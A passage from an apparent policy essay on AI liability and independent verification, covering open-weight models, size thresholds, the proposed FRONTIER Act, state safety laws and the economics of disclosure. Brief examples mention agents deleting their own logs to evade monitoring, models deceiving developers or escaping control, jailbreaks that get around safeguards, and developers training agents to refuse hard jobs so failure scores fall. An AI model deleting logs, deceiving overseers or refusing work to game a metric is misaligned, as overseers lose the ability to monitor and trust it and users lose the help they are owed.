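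These examples show that innovation can thrive when liability is limited, but not that liability would have prevented it. Governments may have protected vaccines and rockets because they already expected large benefits. The examples also provide little evidence about concentration, because Ball does not compare how large and small firms fared.

Ball does not defend the present system either, since he expects courts to extend liability to AI eventually. One of his alternatives is a safe harbour for companies that follow industry best practices. A start-up with a better idea could ignore those practices and rely on its insurance. The practices could still favour large developers if they required a $9 million testing programme.

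Another option would replace most lawsuits with contracts that AI systems negotiate for each use. A developer might promise to cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist but offer a hospital much less. In return, the law would protect developers from other claims. This could reduce legal costs, but developers would compete on how much they could promise, which would favour rich developers in the way Catalini and colleagues describe.

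A reader of Ball's essay replied that the main dispute concerns people who have no contract with the developer. The shoppers whose card numbers were stolen had no such contract. Ball would let contracts include compensation for outsiders, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. But outsiders would not negotiate those contracts, so their protection would depend on what lawmakers required.

#### Models that anyone can download

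Liability is a particular problem for open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to download and run. Suppose people use such a model for 1 billion tasks a year, with the same harm as in the two-firm example. If the developer were liable for all of that harm, even the best level of spending on reliability would leave it with a $19 million annual bill. A company that sells access to its model could cover this by charging 1.9 cents more per task. An open-weight developer may not charge users at all, and it cannot repair or switch off copies that other people run.

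Making a developer liable for every use of the models it publishes could push it to stop publishing them. That could raise concentration among developers, and also among deployers if they lost a cheap alternative to the largest developers' models. The European Union's revised product liability directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

Critics of open models reply that users can remove the safety filters and that an exemption would leave some victims with nobody to sue. It could also encourage developers to publish a risky model rather than sell it and accept liability.

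Catalini and colleagues dispute the first point, because people often get around the filters on closed models too. They argue that open models let far more researchers look for faults, and that widespread use reveals problems a single company would miss. They accept that openness may make the worst misuse more severe, but they expect it to reduce harm on average. They acknowledge that only evidence can settle which effect is larger.

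A compromise would divide liability according to what each party controls. The open-weight developer would be liable for faults it could have found before release, and the deployer would be liable for its own changes and uses, as it partly would be under the AI LEAD Act. Small deployers would then bear more of the cost, even if small open-weight developers bore less.

#### Exempting smaller developers

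A size threshold exempts developers below a certain size or puts stricter duties on those above it. California's SB 1047, for example, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Supporters said the threshold would protect start-ups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Some verification laws also have thresholds.

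In the two-firm example, exempting the small developer would not reduce its spending on reliability, because it spends nothing even under full liability. But its victims would lose $1 million a year in compensation, and the exemption would give it a cost advantage of 1.9 cents a task, which could move sales towards less reliable firms. If a hundred exempt developers of that size replaced the large one, the market would be far less concentrated, but annual harm would rise from $10 million to $100 million.

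A threshold can also discourage growth. If full liability began at 40 million tasks a year, a developer that reached that size would face a $3 million annual bill, or 7.5 cents a task. It might turn customers away to stay below the threshold. Exempting the first $1 million of every developer's annual damages would avoid this jump. The small developer would pay nothing, while the large one would still spend $9 million on reliability because it would pay for all damages above the exemption. Regulators would have to count companies with the same owner as one, or a large developer could split into several companies and claim the exemption for each.

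## What public verification tests and what it publishes

In the two-firm example, the small developer had to find and fix its own faults. Public verification could save it some of that work, but only if the verifier publishes information its engineers can use. They would learn almost nothing from a certificate showing that a rival's product is safe.

### From a claim to a published result

Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent introduces a security flaw into fewer than 1 in 10,000 checkout pages. To check this, someone has to choose a test, get access to the agent, pay for the work, decide what counts as passing and publish the result.

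The choice of test can decide whether an agent passes. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 of an agent's pages has a flaw, a tester would need about 30,000 pages without a flaw. But if flaws appear mainly when the instructions are very long, and the developer chooses test pages that leave out long instructions, the agent could pass easily and still fail real customers. Independent testers can also leave out such cases by accident. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

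The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most advanced AI models, would have each independent verification organization (IVO) propose its own benchmarks and methods. A Commerce Department official would have to approve them before licensing the IVO. The developer would still choose which licensed IVO to hire.

Access determines which problems a tester can find. Someone with an ordinary account can only give the agent tasks and inspect its code. Someone who can read the developer's records might also find complaints from shops, or a warning that managers ignored. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The developer could set security rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO's report would have to describe any important limit on access.

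Developers usually pay for the testing, which gives testers a reason to please them. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both require annual audits. Both forbid developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. A developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The New York State Assembly's bill *A. 11636* (2026) would add yearly verification to New York's law and, from 2029, limit developers to verifiers that a state office has accredited. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs with developers for a time.

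The last decision before publication is which standard to apply. The annual audits in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act mainly check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. Suppose one developer promises to test its agent on 100 pages and does so, while another promises 30,000 and stops at 25,000. Only the first complies, even though the second has much better evidence that its agent is safe. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by letting the government set minimum requirements for frameworks.

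An IVO would have the harder task of judging whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. Two IVOs might also disagree about the same model, because they would have to estimate both its benefits and the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

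### Four things a verifier can publish

**A pass-or-fail result** is the easiest for a small buyer to use. The café owner cannot interpret a table of error rates, but she can look for a seal. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout on a voluntary version of the IVO scheme, proposes a "gold standard" seal for companies that meet an IVO's criteria. But an agent that barely passes gets the same seal as one that is 100 times more reliable. Rivals can tell from the seal that the standard is achievable, but not how to achieve it.

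**A comparable score** shows buyers how much more reliable one product is than another. It would also show a rival how far behind it was, but not why. Scores are comparable only if every developer takes the same test. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would propose its own metrics, so scores from different IVOs might not be comparable unless the government required common tests.

**The test method**, meaning the tasks and how the verifier graded the answers, is more useful to rival engineers and to large buyers with their own engineers, because they can run the test themselves. But developers can train their models on the published tasks, which raises scores without making the models more reliable on other work. A verifier can reduce this problem by publishing only some of the tasks.

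**An account of what failed and how the developer fixed it** can save a rival the most work. Suppose 1 in 500 checkout jobs has very long instructions, and the agent introduces a flaw into 1 in 20 of those. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. A rival whose agent has the same fault would need to test about 30,000 ordinary jobs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If the rival knew that long instructions caused the problem, it would need to test only about 60 jobs with long instructions. A description of the repair would also save it from having to devise its own.

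Such an account helps most buyers less, because they want to know whether the current version works. It can also help criminals if the verifier publishes it before every affected developer has fixed the fault. The verifier could warn other developers privately and publish later, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

### What the FRONTIER Act would publish

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee, and it faces the same January deadline as the liability bills. In September, OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

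The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with the developer's size:

- All developers of such models would publish a report on each new model, including any assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
- Large developers would also publish a safety framework and have an annual audit. A developer is large if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development.
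- Very large developers would also hire an IVO, which would report at least every six months. The thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular IVO report. The full report would describe the IVO's methods, any weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommended, so it could contain three of the four outputs. The bill does not require the fourth, a comparable score.

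The redactions could remove much of what a rival would find useful. Developers could withhold trade secrets and their "risk-prevention mechanisms" from model reports, audits and IVO reports, as well as information that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's monitoring software misses AI agents that delete their own logs. Buyers might learn that the monitoring was inadequate, but the developer could argue for withholding the details because they would reveal how its monitoring works. Rivals would then not learn what to test for.

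The bill has some protection against excessive redaction. Developers would have to explain what kind of information they had removed and why. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could also ask the Commerce Department to review redactions in an IVO report, but rivals and buyers could not.

The bill is weakest on disclosing repairs. Within 14 days of receiving an IVO's report, the developer would have to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about the problems. The IVO would judge whether that was enough, and the developer would send the IVO's opinion to the Commerce Department. But the bill does not require anyone to publish the response or the opinion. The public might read that a developer needed better monitoring, but not how it improved the monitoring or whether the improvement worked.

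The public might also not learn for months that a favourable finding was no longer valid. An IVO that discovered this would have to tell the developer and the government within seven days, but the publication requirement applies only to regular reports, and the next one could be almost six months away.

All of this testing concerns catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk that a model will contribute, in one of several specified ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. That definition would not cover the café owner's bad advice and would rarely cover stolen card numbers. Some of the knowledge gained from testing might still help prevent smaller harms, since software that detects an agent planning a cyberattack might also detect one about to delete a customer's files.

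### How the state laws compare

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on developers' own disclosures. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments that includes how much outside evaluators were involved. It does not require an outside evaluation. New York legislators replaced much of the original bill with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

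Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Apart from the audits, the law closely follows the other two, including their thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

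| Law | Large developers it covers | Independent checks | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | None required | 15 days | Developer's framework and model reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | None required | 72 hours | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Annual audit from 2028 | 72 hours | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
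| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | More than 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Annual audit, plus an IVO for very large developers | 72 hours | Same as Illinois, plus redacted IVO reports |

Because the thresholds differ, a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would need an annual audit under the FRONTIER Act but not under the Illinois law. Neither would require an audit of a company that built an equally capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so more models could fall below it as training becomes more efficient.

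The FRONTIER Act would largely replace the state rules if Congress passed it. The bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic AI risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets.

#### Who writes the summary

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let developers write the public summary of their own audits. Readers can compare the summary only with the parts of the auditor's report that the developer has not redacted. New York's proposed A. 11636 would instead have the verifier write and publish the summary. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and its public statements matched the findings.

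That would probably make the summary more trustworthy, but the New York bill would not require anyone to publish the report itself. Rival engineers could therefore learn less than from an Illinois audit, even if buyers could trust the result more.

#### Incident reports

Reports of serious incidents could be especially useful to other developers, because they describe failures that happened outside a test. But New York's and Illinois's laws exempt these reports from freedom-of-information requests, and the FRONTIER Act would also keep them confidential. All three provide for yearly government reports that combine and anonymize the information. An engineer can't work out what to fix from, for example, a yearly count of models that developers lost control of.

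The definitions also exclude many near misses. In New York and Illinois, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so a developer would probably have to report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. In New York or Illinois, the developer might not have to report it unless someone got hurt or the incident met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed much greater catastrophic risk.

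Governments could make these reports more useful without naming anyone, for example by publishing the type of task, the safeguard that failed and a test for the same fault.

### What a government evaluation can teach rivals

Governments can also test models themselves. In November 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they had tested it on biology, hacking and software development, and compared it with other models. They also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and found that these routinely worked.

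A rival could use the publicly known jailbreaks to test its own model for the same weakness, but it could not repeat the tests that used the UK institute's private jailbreaks. The evaluation also did not give it a design for stronger safeguards. The institute has separately released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which can save a small developer from building its own testing system.

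The hacking scores would be less useful to a developer trying to make its coding agent reliable, because they measure how well a model can attack computer systems, not how often it introduces flaws into a customer's website. A model could get better at attacking systems without introducing fewer flaws.

The following table compares what each arrangement makes public:

| Arrangement | Pass or fail | Comparable score | Test method | Failures and repairs |
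|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No independent verdict | No | Developer's own account | Not required |
| Illinois and FRONTIER Act audits | Whether the developer complied | Not required | Audit method, with redactions | Breaches and recommendations, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act IVO reports | Whether safeguards are adequate | Not required | Yes, with redactions | Weaknesses and recommendations, with redactions, but not the developer's response |
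| Voluntary IVO seal | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| UK and US evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Yes | In part | Failures but not repairs |

Most of these arrangements help buyers and regulators more than they help rival developers. The audits are of limited use even to buyers, because they show whether each developer kept its promises but not which developer's product is more reliable.

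### What AI companies already publish

Verification adds less to public knowledge if companies already publish what they learn. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of these papers, 1,178 (about one in eight) concerned safety or reliability. The companies contributed to 383 of the safety and reliability papers, and the universities to 795.

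Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Other researchers therefore read and build on at least some of what the largest developers learn, even though no law requires those developers to publish it.

But the companies publish mostly on testing models before release and training them to behave as intended. Strauss and colleagues find that only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, compared with 6 per cent of university papers. This category includes medical and financial uses, false answers and coding errors, so it covers both the café owner's lease and the shop's checkout page.

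These percentages are rough. Strauss and colleagues identified high-stakes papers by searching for keywords in titles and abstracts, which could miss some. They also excluded other developers, such as DeepSeek, and system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, which often contain many test results. Counting published papers cannot measure what share of reliability knowledge is public, because it leaves out what companies keep to themselves.

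Only AI developers have full records of how people use their models, which safety incidents occur and how well their internal fixes work. Strauss and colleagues argue that developers have financial reasons not to study or publicise problems that could hurt sales, and that disclosure could expose them to lawsuits. They propose giving outside researchers access to records from AI systems in use, through standard software connections. These records could reveal everyday failures such as misread leases and insecure checkout pages, which the American audits were not designed to find.

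## How published safety results affect spending and entry

Buyers who see published safety results may pay more for reliability, and rival developers can use the results to improve their own systems at less cost. Newcomers gain from better-informed buyers only if their systems are already reliable, but those with less reliable systems can use the results to catch up.

### What buyers learn

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its main example is used cars, some of which are bad ("lemons"). Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could judge quality, owners could sell every car.

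But suppose buyers see only the price. At $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. At $600, the average car is worth only $450 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

The market for AI has not collapsed in this way, partly because buyers can see many of a model's qualities, such as its speed and how well it writes. But reliability is harder to see. As Akerlof points out, when buyers judge a whole group of sellers by its average, most of the reward for one seller's good quality goes to the group rather than to that seller.

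Guarantees, brand names and professional licences help buyers judge quality, but Akerlof warns that they can also concentrate power. In India in the 1960s, long-established firms called managing agencies controlled about two-thirds of the net worth of public limited companies. People starting a factory went to an agency because its reputation reassured investors. An AI start-up with a reliable model but no reputation might similarly have to sell through a company that customers already trust.

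Public verification gives the start-up another way to win trust. Dranove and Jin's research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), mentions the conventional wisdom that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in America in the 1970s.

Suppose each failure costs the customer $1,000, and a newcomer's system fails once in 100,000 tasks. Customers assume it fails once in 10,000, as unknown developers' systems usually do. They expect to lose 10 cents a task instead of 1 cent, so they will pay 9 cents a task less than the system is worth. At 10 million tasks a year, a published result that customers trust would be worth $900,000 a year to the newcomer.

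The same information can hurt small developers whose systems are less reliable. In the two-firm example, the small developer's system fails ten times as often as the large one's. Buyers who cannot tell the two systems apart will pay the same for both. Once a verifier publishes the failure rates, the small developer has to charge 9 cents less per task than its rival if customers bear the losses. Informing buyers can therefore raise market concentration when the largest developers are the most reliable.

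Published failure rates can also raise spending on reliability without liability. If customers bear the losses, know the failure rates and pay the full value of the improvement, the large developer earns an extra dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents, so it spends $9 million, as it would under full liability. But if the losses fall on outsiders, such as the shoppers in the checkout case, the developer's customers have little reason to pay for prevention, whatever the verifier publishes.

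### Why reliable developers may not prove it themselves

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) argues that buyers' suspicion can be enough to make sellers reveal the quality of their products. Suppose a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples and may stay silent about the number inside but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even without competitors.

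Dranove and Jin attribute the same argument to the economist Paul Milgrom. In their account, the best of several competing firms reveals its quality to stand out, the next best then does the same, and so on until only the worst stays silent. If AI developers behaved like this, they would publish their failure rates without needing a law to require it.

Grossman argues that a warranty can replace disclosure when quality is too costly to check. A car buyer cannot inspect the engineering but can see whether the car breaks down, and a promise to pay for breakdowns costs a maker of unreliable cars more. Buyers should therefore distrust any seller that offers less than a full warranty.

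The low caps on damages in AI developers' contracts are weaker evidence of unreliability than Grossman's reasoning implies, because he assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. A coding agent's failures also depend on the customer's instructions and on whether anyone checks the code. A full warranty would leave the customer little reason to check, so even the developer of a very reliable agent might not offer one.

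#### Costs, ignorance and inattention

The argument for voluntary disclosure also fails when testing is expensive. Suppose a test that customers trust costs $300,000 a year. The newcomer with 10 million tasks would still gain $600,000 after paying for it. An equally reliable developer with 2 million tasks would earn only $180,000 more from customers, so it would not take the test. Buyers could then no longer treat the lack of a published result as proof of poor quality. Dranove and Jin note, however, that if cost is the only reason sellers don't disclose, forcing all of them to do so would cost society more than the information is worth.

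Asseyer and Weksler point out in *Certification Design with Common Values* that sellers must also know their own quality. A small developer that has never tested its agent on tens of thousands of jobs may not know how often the agent fails. A duty to publish could even discourage the developer from finding out. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to publish every result.

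Some buyers do not draw the conclusions that Grossman expects. Restaurants, for example, rarely displayed their hygiene reports until the law required it, and diners did not assume that every restaurant that didn't display a report was filthy. The café owner with the misread lease probably doesn't know that chatbots have reliability scores, so a missing score would not worry her.

Developers may choose not to publish safety results even when publishing is free and buyers would take notice. The economists Hotz and Xiao show that better information can make customers more willing to switch between products that differ in several ways. Firms then compete harder on price, which can reduce profits even for firms with good products. Lower prices would benefit customers at first, but lower profits could also reduce the number of developers the market can support.

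### When scores mislead buyers

If every developer must publish a score, none can stay silent, but they may still be tempted to manipulate their scores. Dranove and Jin describe how hospital report cards can encourage doctors to avoid the sickest patients. Similarly, a developer could train its coding agent to refuse jobs with very long instructions. The agent's failure rate would fall, but the shops with those jobs would get no help. A verifier could discourage this by also publishing the refusal rate.

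Developers may also neglect whatever the score leaves out. If verifiers measure only security flaws, a developer might spend less on preventing its agent from charging customers twice. Adding measures reduces this problem but makes testing more expensive and the results harder for small buyers to understand.

The verifier may have its own reasons to mislead. American garages that test cars' exhaust emissions can attract customers by passing cars that should fail, so many local authorities send test cars anonymously to catch them. A government could similarly check AI verifiers by giving them systems with known faults.

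Published safety scores can mislead even when verifiers are honest, if developers choose which scores to publish. Suppose an agent's true score is 80, and three imprecise verifiers give it 76, 80 and 84. The developer publishes only the 84. Requiring the developer to publish every score would remove this bias.

#### Exact scores or a pass mark?

Buyers can learn more from a pass mark than from exact scores. Suppose buyers would pay 9 cents a task extra for an excellent system and 2 cents extra for a mediocre one, and testing costs each developer 3 cents a task. If the verifier publishes exact scores, only the excellent system's developer takes the test. If the verifier instead publishes only a pass mark that both systems would earn, buyers will pay the average, 5.5 cents extra, so both developers take the test. Buyers then can't tell the two systems apart, but they learn that the mediocre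 one is better than those that would fail.

*Coarse Grades* finds that the most informative voluntary scheme always withholds some detail, because doing so attracts extra participants, who add more information than the missing detail removes. Under plausible conditions, the best scheme is a plain pass or fail. But rival engineers learn almost nothing from a pass mark, so the scheme that best informs buyers may be the worst for spreading knowledge about reliability.

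### What rivals learn

Rivals gain most when a verifier publishes methods they can use. In the two-firm example under full liability, the large developer pays 1.9 cents a task, including 0.9 cents for reliability, and the small one pays 10 cents, all of it in damages. The following table shows how these costs change if the large developer's methods become public and free to adopt.

| How much the methods help the small developer | Its failure rate | Its cost per task | Compared with the large developer |
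|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 in 10,000 | 10 cents | 8.1 cents more |
| They halve its failures | 1 in 20,000 | 5 cents | 3.1 cents more |
| They divide its failures by five | 1 in 50,000 | 2 cents | 0.1 cents more |
| They work as well as for the large developer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 cent | 0.9 cents less |

If the small developer can make full use of the published methods, its cost falls below the large developer's, because the large developer still pays to develop them. Even if the methods only halve its failures, they remove more than half of the small developer's disadvantage.

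Adopting a published method usually costs money because engineers have to adapt it. Every $100,000 a year spent on this work adds 1 cent per task to the small developer's cost. If full adoption cost $90,000 a year, the two developers would have equal costs per task.

It is uncertain how often one developer's methods would work for another. Different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes, which suggests that a test written for one would often expose faults in others. Fixes may transfer less easily, because they can depend on how a developer trained its model.

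### When copying weakens the incentive to spend

Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, analyses firms that invest in research to lower their costs when part of what each learns leaks to the others. The knowledge a firm can use is

z = m + θM

where m is the firm's own research spending, M is the total spending of its rivals, and θ is the share of their results that leaks. If θ is 0, each firm has only its own results. If θ is 1, every firm can use everything.

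Leakage gives each firm less reason to do research, because its rivals share the benefit. But it also reduces the total research the industry needs, because firms don't have to repeat one another's work. Spence shows that subsidies can restore the incentive while keeping this saving.

Suppose there are ten developers, each the size of the large one in the two-firm example and each fully liable for the harm its own systems cause. The same formula for reliability gives these results, in millions of dollars a year:

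| Arrangement | Total reliability spending | Total remaining harm | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Full sharing | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Full sharing, with a 90 per cent subsidy | 30.6 | 31.6 | 62.2 |

Without sharing, each developer spends $9 million, mostly on discovering the same things as the others. With full sharing, $9 million in total makes every developer as reliable as before, so the industry saves $81 million and harm stays the same. Another dollar of research would then prevent about $10 of harm across the industry but only $1 for the developer that paid for it, so no developer spends more. A subsidy that covers 90 per cent of the cost removes this gap.

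#### Losing customers as well as secrets

This calculation leaves out the customers a developer can win by being more reliable than its rivals. Suppose one large developer with 1 billion tasks competes with 100 small ones, each with 10 million. Without sharing, the large developer spends $9 million on reliability, and the industry causes $110 million of harm a year, of which the small developers cause $100 million.

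Suppose the large developer's methods become public and fully usable, and it loses half its sales to the small developers. It cuts its spending to about $6.1 million because it has fewer failures of its own to prevent. Total harm still falls to about $28 million, because all 101 developers use its methods. Its spending could fall to $800,000 before harm rose above $110 million. But if it stopped spending and nobody took its place, harm would reach $200 million.

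Sharing results looks so good in this example partly because the invented formula makes the first few million dollars of spending very effective. If a research project needed $50 million before it produced anything, the prospect of losing customers might stop a developer from funding it at all.

Liability preserves some of a developer's incentive to spend on reliability when rivals can copy its methods. The spending still reduces the damages the developer must pay, even though copying removes most of its advantage in winning customers from those rivals.

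One compromise is to publish methods after a delay. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, cite patents as an example of a middle ground between secrecy and full disclosure, since patents give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how an invention works. The paper does not suggest that developers should patent their models. A verifier could let a developer keep a new repair private for a year, but during that year rivals' systems would continue to have failures that the repair would have prevented.

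#### Waiting for a rival to go first

Developers can also learn from each other's product launches, which affects when they enter a market. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two developers that can either release a new technology immediately or test it privately first. Their technologies share some risks, so if one developer releases early, the other learns something about whether its own technology is safe.

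Each developer may therefore wait for the other to take the risk. As a result, only one developer may release early, or neither, even when the two would earn more in total if both did. But the first to release also wins more customers, and if that advantage is large enough, both release too soon.

Better testing does not always prevent such a race. When private tests are perfect, neither developer needs to learn from the other's launch, but each may still rush to win customers. Choi and colleagues find that a race becomes more likely as the developers' risks become more alike. In their model, improving imperfect tests can make a race either more or less likely. Public test results could reduce the temptation to wait for the other developer to launch, but policymakers would have to address the advantage of being first separately.

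### Why companies may do too little verification

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the deployers who check AI systems' work. When a bank checks an agent's decisions carefully, it can produce tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other deployers use. The bank pays for all of the checking but receives only part of the benefit.

In their model, each deployer bears a share ϑ of the social cost of unverified AI output, and each extra unit of checking costs more than the one before. A deployer adds checking until

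cost of a little more checking = ϑ × the social benefit of that checking

Deployers do the right amount of verification if ϑ is 1 and too little if it is less than 1, and they stop checking as it approaches 0. The claim that companies undersupply verification therefore depends on their bearing less than the full social cost.

Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance to raise this share, ϑ. But making each company pay for all the harm its own systems cause would not raise ϑ to 1. In the ten-developer example, every developer is fully liable, yet each counts only a tenth of the benefit of adding to shared knowledge, so ϑ is 0.1.

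Catalini and colleagues also propose that governments pay for knowledge that many companies would use, through public records of failures and outcomes, standard testing tools and common formats for audits. Governments would subsidise independent experts to test widely used systems and publish what they find. The researchers expect that without these measures, companies will keep repeating mistakes that others have already discovered.

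### Could verification favour large developers?

The fixed cost of an audit is a greater burden for small developers. If an annual audit costs $1 million, it adds 0.1 cents a task for the large developer in the two-firm example and 10 cents for the small one, which doubles the small one's bill. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as the audit laws do with their size thresholds. But an exempt developer has no independent proof that its system is reliable, so a cautious bank may refuse to buy from it.

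Governments could solve this by paying for voluntary tests. If each test cost $300,000 a year, testing 100 small developers would cost $30 million a year. Free testing software would reduce the bill and let developers find faults before they applied.

Tests can also favour the kinds of product that established companies sell. Asawa and Gonzalez complain that the leading developers decide which outside evaluators get access, what they may examine and how much they publish. Evaluators may therefore design their methods around those developers' general-purpose models. On a benchmark that covers medicine, law and programming, a newcomer's tool that only writes checkout pages would get a poor overall score, even if those pages were the safest on the market.

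The remedy is to publish a separate result for each use and to measure how often a system causes harm rather than whether its developer follows particular procedures. Public testing tools also help, because they let a newcomer show how its product performs without waiting for an evaluator to choose to test it.

#### A few dominant verifiers

Verification could become concentrated if the best experts gather in a few companies, as Catalini and colleagues expect. Those companies would also be able to assess new cases more cheaply because they would have records of past failures and disputes. A dominant verifier could charge high fees, which small developers would find hardest to pay.

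Adding more verifiers may not improve safety ratings. Dranove and Jin find that the effect of competition between verifiers is ambiguous in theory, because it can improve ratings but also lets sellers shop around for a generous one. Publishing the test methods would let outsiders catch lenient or careless verifiers, however many there were. If a few verifiers dominated, the market for AI itself need not become concentrated, because even a single verifier could help small developers enter by charging them low fees.

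#### Knowledge that small developers cannot afford to use

Some published knowledge is useful only to companies with a lot of computing power. If a repair requires $5 million of retraining, the cost spread over a year's sales is half a cent per task for the large developer and 50 cents for the small one. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that the data, staff and computing power needed to train the most advanced models are increasingly hard for others to obtain. They propose new nonprofit institutions, supported by governments, industry and philanthropists, to do advanced research and share it responsibly.

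Other findings cost little to act on. A small developer that learned about the coding fault with very long instructions could warn customers or send coding jobs with such instructions to a human programmer, even if it could not afford to retrain its model.

An audit costs a developer money immediately, but smaller rivals benefit only if someone publishes methods they can afford to use, which the current audit laws do not ensure. Audits of developers just above the size thresholds are therefore more likely to raise market concentration than to lower it. Subsidised tests and published methods could make them more likely to lower it.

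### Do AI companies keep their reliability methods secret?

Requiring developers to publish a safety method weakens their incentive to develop it only if they would otherwise have kept it secret. The leading AI companies already publish widely cited safety research. They apparently expect to gain more than they lose by publishing, perhaps because it attracts researchers and reassures customers. A law requiring them to publish this kind of research would therefore probably do little to discourage them from doing it.

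Strauss and colleagues found that companies publish far less about failures in actual use. Catalini and colleagues advise firms to build private records of failures and near misses, and tell investors to look for companies that have them. Records that attract investors are worth protecting, although developers might also keep them secret to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits.

The commercial value of secrecy also depends on the type of failure. A customer will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete their files, so a developer that shares its method of preventing this may lose sales. The same customer would pay almost nothing for a slightly lower chance of a global disaster, because everyone else would receive nearly all the benefit. A developer therefore loses little by sharing methods that prevent disasters. But some methods help with both kinds of failure. Software that detects an agent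 using computing power without permission can save a customer money and reveal a more dangerous loss of control.

AI companies probably protect their failure records, and the repairs based on them, as secrets, but don't protect most of their general safety research this way. Rivals would learn the most from the failure records, but publishing them also carries the greatest risk of discouraging companies from finding and fixing failures. Subsidies or a delay before publication would therefore be most useful for these records.

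## Evidence on liability from aircraft, medicine, vaccines and oil wells

Legislators and courts have sharply raised or lowered liability in several industries, and economists have measured what followed. The most convincing studies compare firms or products that a new rule affected with similar ones that it did not. Most measure either safety or research. Only a study of Texas oil wells also carefully measures which firms left the market.

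### Research spending across manufacturing

Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared liability insurance costs with research spending at large American manufacturers from 1980 to 1984. Where expected insurance costs were low or moderate, firms with higher costs spent more on research relative to their sales. Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability raised this ratio by 15 per cent at the average level of liability costs. Where expected costs were very high, firms with higher costs spent less on research relative to their sales.

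Galasso and Luo (2019) point out in *Punishing Robots* that the link came mainly from research into products rather than manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that firms were redesigning their products to make them safer.

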